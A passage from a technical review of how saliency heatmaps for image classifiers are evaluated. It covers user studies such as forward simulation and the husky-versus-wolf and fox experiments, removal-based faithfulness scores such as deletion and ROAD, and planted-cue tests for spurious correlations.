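Researchers can give people a task with a right answer and count how often they get it right, instead of asking for their opinion. The most common task is forward simulation, in which people predict what the classifier will output for a new image. Researchers get the right answer by running the classifier, so they don't need to know what a correct explanation looks like. In other tasks, people distinguish the classifier's correct labels from its mistakes, or name the class that a heatmap explains. A second group has to do the same task without the explanation so that researchers can tell whether the explanation helped.

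### Naming the class

Selvaraju and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for Grad-CAM. They chose photographs with objects from exactly two categories, such as a horse and a person, and made an explanation for one of the categories. Forty-three crowdworkers then had to say which category the explanation showed. They were right 44 per cent of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 61 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

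The task favours heatmaps that highlight the object, so a faithful heatmap that highlights the background may score badly. A high score therefore shows that viewers can tell which label a heatmap belongs to, but not that the network used the highlighted region.

Researchers still use the task. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used it with 200 participants from 21 countries, who looked at heatmaps for photographs that each contained at least two different objects. They learned which object was the target only after answering, so the label could not influence how they read the heatmap.

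### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for the largest of these experiments, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first studied five images with the classifier's prediction for each, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps, though they could look back at the five examples. Everyone did this three times with different images.

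Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents a method from scoring well just by giving away the label. For instance, a method could put a dot on the left for "husky" and on the right for "wolf". Participants who saw the dots during the test would get every answer right without learning anything about the classifier.

There were two control groups. One saw no heatmaps. The other saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture and ignores the classifier, in case any overlay helps simply by making people look harder. Each participant belonged to one group, and about 30 people per group passed the attention checks. The score for a method is

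$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{share of correct predictions after training with heatmaps}}{\text{share of correct predictions after training without them}}$$

The experiment had three scenarios. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. It mislabelled half of the images, so a participant who named the actual animal would score 50 per cent. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet50 distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, which it often confuses, and it also mislabelled half of the images. Without heatmaps, participants averaged 62, 75 and 60 per cent correct.

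In the table, bold marks a significant improvement over having no heatmap.

| Heatmap shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
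| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people correctly predicted the output of a classifier for huskies and wolves 82 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent. To predict it well, they had to notice that the background affected the output more than the animal did. Raters who expect the muzzle to be highlighted would probably give such heatmaps low scores, even though the heatmaps improved people's predictions.

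No method was best on every dataset. Of the six methods, the plain gradient tied for last on the huskies and tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on the size of the cue. A large patch of background appears as speckle in a gradient heatmap, while Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show a vein or the edge of a leaf.

They also conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since participants shown these maps scored slightly below the no-heatmap group in two scenarios and slightly above it in the third.

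### Why heatmaps did not help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure. The first was that the fox heatmaps were less faithful. They measured this with a removal score called Deletion, which is good if the classifier's output falls quickly when the pixels ranked most important are removed. The fox heatmaps' scores did not stand out. In the other two scenarios, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores.

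The results show that a good Deletion score does not guarantee that a heatmap will help people. Each scenario compares only six methods, and Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so the results do not establish that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful. A faithful heatmap may also be unhelpful because it is too speckled to read.

The second possible reason was complexity, which they estimated by how well each heatmap compresses as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others.

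The third was that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for, so it helps little if it highlights the ears on both kinds of fox. They used a computed measure of visual similarity and found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which was very much the case for the foxes.

This is the most convincing of the three, but the correlation is based on only three pairs of classes. Anything else unusual about the foxes would produce the same pattern. A better test would keep the foxes and add explanations that name the feature, to see whether predictions improve.

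### Ratings, tasks and scores for the same heatmaps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) applied all three kinds of evaluation to one set of heatmaps. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps, estimated how accurate a ResNet50 was on that class, and then predicted which of six more images it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

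| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven computed scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings showed no clear difference between the methods, but Grad-CAM ranked first on the tasks and Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed scores. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, but on single images they significantly outperformed only the LIME group.

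Average satisfaction ranked the methods in the same order as task performance, although the differences in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. Insertion, a score computed by restoring the important pixels to a blurred image, also ranked Grad-CAM first. Neither the ratings nor the tasks showed a significant difference between Guided Backpropagation and LIME.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its heatmaps had better scores. This was true for Deletion and for localisation with two of the three methods. Several other scores showed the opposite; with LIME, for example, a better Insertion score went with worse estimates. These results are fragile because there were only twelve classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for some classes being easier to judge than others.

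They suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomisation test is a strong reason against using it for audits, since Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from its presentation. Its heatmaps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's were laid over a faint copy and Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. However, every group also saw the original photograph above the heatmap.

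The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show that any of the three helped. An error rate of 37 per cent is high for this task. ResNet50 labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test images were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

### Believing wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They ran nineteen studies with fifty crowdworkers each, using bird photographs and ImageNet images. They hid the predicted class names so participants had to rely on the explanations.

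Besides Grad-CAM, the study tested three networks that produce an explanation as part of classifying an image. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet compares regions of the image with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. ProtoTree makes such comparisons in sequence through a decision tree.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the correct one, where guessing gives 25 per cent. These are the results for birds:

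| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct label when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct label when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

People shown Grad-CAM explanations believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and warn that explanations can create trust even when a prediction is wrong. But they had no group that judged predictions without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had no basis for judging. That is true, but its answers would have shown how often people say "correct" by default.

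The second task gave a clearer result. When the network was wrong, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps found the correct label about as often as by guessing. When asked instead for the label the network had predicted, they identified it 53.6 per cent of the time for these images. The heatmaps gave them some idea of what the network had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was correct.

Participants also overestimated their own understanding. On average they rated it 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but only 3.5 once they had seen their scores.

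The results for the prototype networks are harder to interpret. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions about a bird, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants made only the last two. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying an explanation removes one of the properties under test. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the activation values and sorted prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't reach decisions that way. Still, people's judgements of similarity were almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's (0.06). This is a problem for any explanation that relies on a person seeing why two patches match.

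### Heatmaps against similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, included a group without explanations. 320 laypeople saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the label. Others saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, meaning the training photographs with that label that the network represents most similarly to it. Another group saw heatmaps from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

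The images came from ImageNet as a whole or from its 120 dog breeds. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and half of those were wrong because the researchers had altered the image to make the network misclassify it.

| Shown besides label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
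| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours helped most. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The neighbours were real lorikeets with quite different colouring, so users could see that the label was wrong. A heatmap on the bird would have looked equally reasonable for either label. Eleven machine-learning researchers showed the same pattern. They were correct 77 per cent of the time with neighbours and 68 per cent with Grad-CAM, but the group was very small.

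On the dog images, people performed significantly worse when shown nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. The neighbours were often of a nearly identical breed, which seemed to confirm a wrong label.

This result depends on how many labels are wrong. On unaltered dog photographs, neighbours raised people's accuracy from 75.1 to 79.6 per cent when the label was right and lowered it from 41.7 to 33.0 per cent when it was wrong. If half the labels are right, people score 58.4 per cent without neighbours and 56.3 per cent with them. If four fifths are right, they score 68.4 per cent without neighbours and 70.2 per cent with them. Accuracy is the same with or without neighbours when about two thirds of the labels are right.

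Nguyen and colleagues saw the same reversal when they reweighted their results to match ordinary dog photographs, and neighbours then performed best. An explanation that makes people agree with the classifier more often will look helpful whenever the classifier is usually right. For someone whose job is to catch errors, people's accuracy on wrong labels matters more.

Their data also help answer the question that Kim and colleagues left open. On unaltered images, where half the labels were wrong, people without an explanation accepted the label 62 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 67 per cent on dogs. These rates were 64 and 69 per cent with Grad-CAM, and 64 and 73 per cent with neighbours. People therefore tend to accept labels even without an explanation, and explanations slightly strengthen this tendency.

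### Real photographs against synthetic pictures

Forward simulation also works for parts of a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two photographs activates a given feature map in Inception V1 more strongly. As a guide, participants saw either feature visualisations or real photographs that produce very strong and very weak responses.

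In the first experiment, the ten participants answered correctly 82 per cent of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92 per cent with the photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Without a guide, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 against 91 per cent, and experts and laypeople did not differ significantly.

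Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline, so they were surprised that the photographs helped people more than the synthetic pictures did. This result counts against feature visualisation, although people's 82 per cent accuracy with the synthetic pictures shows that those are informative too.

The task was designed to get the best possible performance. One photograph activated the feature map very strongly and the other very weakly, so people may do much worse on ordinary images. Participants could also match photographs by general resemblance. If every strongly activating photograph shows a dog on grass, someone can correctly pick another dog on grass without knowing whether the feature map responds to the dog or the grass.

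Some newer tests have a right answer but do not require people to predict the network's output. In *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, the paper's own method, against 58 per cent with ACE and 34 per cent with a third method. People can evidently recognise ConEx's concepts, but the task does not show whether knowing them helps anyone predict a label.

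### Useful without being faithful

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. That heatmap cannot be faithful, because it contains no information about the network. It may still help by drawing users' attention to the main object, so that they can judge the label from their own knowledge. Users' success at deciding whether a label is right is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

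Asking people to predict the classifier's output is a better test, because ordinary knowledge helps less when the classifier behaves oddly. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, maps that did not depend on the classifier gave no clear benefit. But a partly unfaithful explanation can still help people predict well if the region it highlights usually appears with the real evidence.

The regions highlighted in a prototype explanation might also help a person guess the label even when much of the network's evidence came from elsewhere in the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested a version of ProtoPNet that runs on a vision Transformer, which mixes information from the whole image into every region. When the network had to process each highlighted region on its own, its accuracy on birds fell by 40 percentage points, because much of the evidence it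 had used came from outside those regions.

A faithful explanation can also fail to help people. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so participants could in principle work out its choice from the four heatmaps. Even when BagNet was right, they identified its choice only 50 per cent of the time, because the heatmaps looked too similar.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly varied how correct the explanations were. They used artificial time series instead of images so that participants could not rely on knowledge of the world. They also simulated the classifier, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined its output. The highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Two hundred people practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the output for 20 more.

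Predictions were worse at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. If the same holds for images, small improvements in a faithfulness score may not matter to users, while large errors do. It may not hold, because people can often recognise what a misplaced heatmap was meant to cover in a photograph but not in an abstract curve.

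Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

When Baer and colleagues asked people what the classifier used, some described the wrong pattern even though their predictions had been accurate. The same could easily happen with the husky classifier. Someone who thinks it responds to snow and someone who thinks it responds to any pale background will make the same predictions for most photographs. To find out who is right, a researcher would have to include a husky on a pale background without snow, such as a sandy beach.

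## Computed scores and tests with a known answer

Studies with people are slow, so researchers have also devised scores that a program can compute from the model, the image and the heatmap. The calculation uses no human judgments, but someone has to choose its settings, and that choice can change which explanation method scores best. Researchers also train networks to rely on a cue they planted, so that they know what a correct explanation should show.

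### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used scores remove pixels and track the classifier's output. For deletion, a program ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores, removes the highest-ranked ones, runs the classifier, removes the next ones, and so on. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write the score as the average output over $L$ steps:

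$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_{-k})_c$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the image without its $k$ top-ranked pixels and $m(\cdot)_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. A low score is good, because the output should fall quickly if the top-ranked pixels matter. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. If $x_{+k}$ contains only the $k$ top-ranked pixels, the score is

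$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_{+k})_c$$

and a high value is good.

Suppose the classifier that detects snow labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" with probability 0.90. The photograph is divided into four patches: lower snow, upper snow, the dog's face and the dog's body. One heatmap ranks them in that order, and another ranks the face first, then the body, lower snow and upper snow. The program paints removed patches grey, which gives these (invented) probabilities of "wolf":

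| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow ranked first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Dog ranked first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Each score is the average of the four values after the start. Deletion correctly prefers the snow heatmap.

If the program instead paints removed patches white, the "wolf" probability hardly changes, because the classifier responds to white much as it does to snow. The probabilities might be 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 with the snow ranked first, and 0.92, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 with the dog ranked first. The two heatmaps then score 0.92 and 0.94, so the clear difference between their scores is gone, although the model, the photograph and the heatmaps haven't changed.

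Several variants address other weaknesses. A heatmap can do well on deletion by highlighting a few pixels whose removal happens to disrupt the network, so one variant removes whole segments of the image instead. Another, called Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in output correlates with the sum of their heatmap scores, which tests the whole heatmap and not just its highest-scoring pixels. Gevaert and colleagues also propose counting how many pixels the program must remove before the label changes, since another class's score can rise above the original class's score even if the original score stays the same.

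### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel always means replacing its value. Gevaert and colleagues compare three replacements, each with a drawback.

| Replacement | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The average colour of the dataset | A pixel that was already close to average barely changes, and a large flat patch keeps its outline |
| Random noise | It destroys the content but adds even more sharp artificial detail than a flat colour |
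| A blurred copy of the image | It avoids most of the artificial detail but may leave some of the original information |

Altered pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. If blacking out part of a photograph lowers the output, the cause may be the loss of those pixels or the black patch itself. Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing 15 per cent of the pixels to limit this second effect. Networks also differ in how they respond to damaged pictures, so deletion scores are safer for comparing methods on one network than for comparing networks.

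Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which retrains the network on the altered images so that it has seen holes during training. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained network can learn to use other parts of the picture. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. The retrained network may even learn to predict the label from the shape of the hole.

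ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and fills removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. If two removed pixels lie between brightnesses of 2 and 8, for example, they become 4 and 6, and no sharp edge appears. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts*, applied ROAD to mammograms at five removal levels, from 1 to 20 per cent of the breast. The resulting score compares removing the lowest-ranked pixels with removing the highest-ranked:

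$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k}\bigl[s(x \text{ without the lowest } k\%) - s(x \text{ without the highest } k\%)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for cancer. An uninformative heatmap gets about 0. Taking the difference also cancels any harm that interpolation does equally to both versions of the image.

A breast MRI study shows how much the choice of replacement can affect deletion scores. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, computed these scores on 116 test scans for a vision Transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which makes the Transformer skip a patch. The table gives some of their results. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout traces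 how information passes through the Transformer's layers.

| Deletion score, lower is better | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method does about as well as a random order, though HiResCAM does slightly worse. The first few black patches probably disrupted the model regardless of what they covered. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, and scores near 0.35 are close to the one third expected from a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the image. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.18.

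Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout do swap places, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The stronger result is that black patches failed to separate good methods from random guessing. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of scans, so the numbers may not carry over to better models. Attention masking also can't be used on convolutional networks, because they have no attention to mask.

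### Stability, sparsity and localisation

Other scores measure other qualities. A common one for stability is Max-Sensitivity, which looks for the largest change in the heatmap $E$ among images $y$ that differ from $x$ by at most a small amount $r$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|E(x)-E(y)\|$$

In practice, a program tries a limited number of slightly altered copies; Gevaert and colleagues used fifty. If three copies changed the heatmap by 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, the score would be the largest change, 0.30. Lower scores are better. The formula does not account for changes in the model's output, so it penalises a faithful heatmap that changes because the model's behaviour did.

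For sparsity, many researchers use the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the heatmap's $d$ absolute scores from the smallest, $a_1$, to the largest, $a_d$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{a_k}{\sum_j a_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

An even heatmap scores 0, and one with all its weight on a single pixel scores nearly 1 if there are many pixels. The small Grad-CAM heatmap worked out earlier for "husky" has the values 2, 0.8, 0 and 0, so it scores 0.61. The one for "wolf" has the values 0, 1.4, 0.3 and 1, so it scores 0.45. The "husky" heatmap is sparser, but sparsity doesn't measure whether a heatmap is correct.

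The pointing game measures localisation. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the region that people marked, and a miss otherwise:

$$\text{Pointing game} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) call this score "extremely loose", since one pixel decides the result. If the marked object fills 40 per cent of the picture, a random point hits it 40 per cent of the time. Jaheen therefore reports the chance level for each mammogram and adds a measure that uses the whole heatmap. This measure is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the average heatmap score inside the lesion and the average elsewhere in the breast, so a uniform heatmap scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion.

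Even with a correction for chance, localisation uses a human outline as a stand-in for the model's evidence, which can mislead. In Jaheen's study, three convolutional networks classified 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, and Grad-CAM's peak fell within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 58 per cent of non-dense breasts but only 44 per cent of dense ones. The heatmaps usually did mark pixels that mattered to the classifier, since the ROAD test gave a positive gain in at least 94 per cent of views for each of three explanation methods. When Jaheen filled in the lesions from the surrounding tissue, the cancer score fell less in dense breasts. The classifiers relied less on the lesions there, so some of the heatmaps that missed the lesion were probably accurate.

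### Fourteen scores on the same heatmaps

If several scores measure the same quality, they should rank explanation methods similarly. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues) tested this with 14 scores: six for faithfulness, three for stability, three for simplicity and two for dependence on the model's weights or the chosen class. The study applied them to nine explanation methods and to three dummies that are clearly not explanations: random numbers, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. The images were 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, classified by ResNet50 and VGG16, and 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, classified by another ResNet50.

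They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If $p$ pairs of methods come in the same order in both rankings and $q$ pairs come in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means that half the pairs agree. Two of the simplicity scores, one of them the Gini index, were nearly interchangeable, with $\tau$ between 0.94 and 1. Among the six faithfulness scores, no pair agreed significantly on all the models and datasets.

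The replacement value mattered here too. When deletion removed single pixels, $\tau$ between the rankings produced by some replacement values was below 0.2. At 0.2, changing the replacement value leaves 60 per cent of the pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. Removing square patches gave much more stable rankings, with $\tau$ above 0.85. Stassin and colleagues recommend trying several replacement values, and their results also support removing patches instead of single pixels.

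The fixed blob also got the best possible result on Max-Sensitivity, because it never changes. The edge detector was among the best methods on another stability score. The random map ranked well on both deletion scores with ResNet50, and no faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies at the bottom.

Some of these results are less damning than they look. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob may well cover more of the evidence than a poor explanation method does. This doesn't explain the random map's good score, which probably arises because the map scatters the damage over the whole picture, disturbing a network more than one compact hole of the same area. Stassin and colleagues note that gradient methods, which also highlight scattered pixels, usually score best on such tests. They suggest using deletion to compare methods whose heatmaps look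 alike, such as Grad-CAM and its relatives.

Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 explanation methods on eight datasets and found that a method's results on one dataset did not predict its results on another. This makes general claims that one method is "more faithful" than another hard to defend. They advise computing the scores again for each model and dataset.

### Do the scores track human judgement?

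Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, concluded that scores computed with people are not correlated with those computed without them. They used ten photographs of faces, five angry and five happy, and an existing emotion classifier. They made heatmaps with the gradient, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, then masked everything except the top-ranked pixels, revealing from 5 to 60 per cent of each picture in ten steps. At every step, 62 crowdworkers said whether the face was angry or happy, or that they did not know. The classifier labelled the same masked pictures.

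People did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and the gradient. The gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the picture was visible. The classifier did not rank the methods consistently, and it sometimes did best with the gradient, which helped people least. Biessmann and Refiano compared these rankings but did not report a correlation coefficient, so "not correlated" means the rankings did not match.

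The participants judged the emotion rather than predicting the classifier's answer, so the experiment measures how recognisable the visible pixels are. Guided Backpropagation draws the edges of a face even for a network with random weights, so it would help people recognise a smile regardless of what the classifier had used.

The classifier was also very weak. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), an earlier and longer version of the study, shows that the classifier was right on about 59 per cent of the 114 angry and happy faces in the dataset. Always answering "happy" would have been right on 61 per cent. A removal score has little to measure when the model barely responds to the emotion. The study is good evidence that helping people see a face differs from preserving a classifier's output, but it doesn't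 show whether deletion scores agree with human judgement for a competent classifier.

The 2019 version also reports a drawback of explanations that people find easy to read. When the classifier was wrong, participants tended to give the same wrong answer more often with Guided Backpropagation than with the other methods.

In the larger task experiments by Colin and colleagues and by Kares and colleagues, some scores agreed with people's performance and others conflicted with it. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* reports a more favourable result, from a user study in which its score agreed with human intuition. To compute the score, Tan hides random parts of an image many times and checks whether the parts that change the prediction most also change the explanation most. The agreement makes the score more plausible, but computed scores were supposed to replace people's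 intuition about heatmaps.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue experiment, researchers build a shortcut into the training data, confirm that the network has learned it, and then test whether an explanation reveals it. In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that told huskies from wolves. They showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

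| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so this is evidence that an explanation can reveal an unknown cue. But the case was easy, because the snow was large and visible, both mistakes pointed to it, and almost half the students had already thought of it. There was also no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

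Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested many more methods. They pasted all the birds in a dataset onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty skies and forests with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. They then used the similarity index SSIM, where 1 means identical, to compare the heatmaps from 15 methods with two reference maps.

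One reference gave all the importance to the background. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The other reference weighted the background by the heatmap the method produced for the same background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this reference, and VarGrad, one of the two variants that had scored below 0.08, scored highest, at 0.98.

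Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the planted background. The second reference is weak evidence for this because it compares each method with itself. An edge detector would probably score well too, since the edges of the bamboo are the same with and without a dog. The first reference supports the conclusion for most of the methods, though it assumes that the network relied evenly on the background and not at all on the animal.

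They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For one that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. The testers more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Its heatmaps would have helped little, since an image's heatmap looked much the same whether the network had learned the right or the wrong label for it.

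### When nobody has told the user what to look for

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can check for this in a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the developer has no such suspicion. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, pairing each cue with one class. They counted a network as reliant on a cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10 per cent.

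They then made three comparisons, again with SSIM. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, where the network estimates a child's stage of bone growth.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
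| Reliant against sound network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that all four methods find a visible tag when the network relies on it, Guided Backpropagation best of all. But the scores in the middle row are not much lower, because the heatmaps also highlight the tag for a network that ignores it. This could lead a developer to raise a false alarm. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76 against 0.71).

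The bottom row covers the case where a developer looks only at images without the tag. Guided Backpropagation gives very similar heatmaps for both networks, so nothing would arouse suspicion. The other three methods give fairly different heatmaps, but two sound networks trained separately might differ as much, and the developer would have no sound network to compare against. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew about it.

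Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps but could not reveal a cue the user had not defined. A third approach ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It also worked only if the user chose an image containing the cue.

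In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants learned of possible cues in advance. These are the median ratings out of 5:

| Shown with the predictions | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Reliant, not told | Reliant, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
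| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

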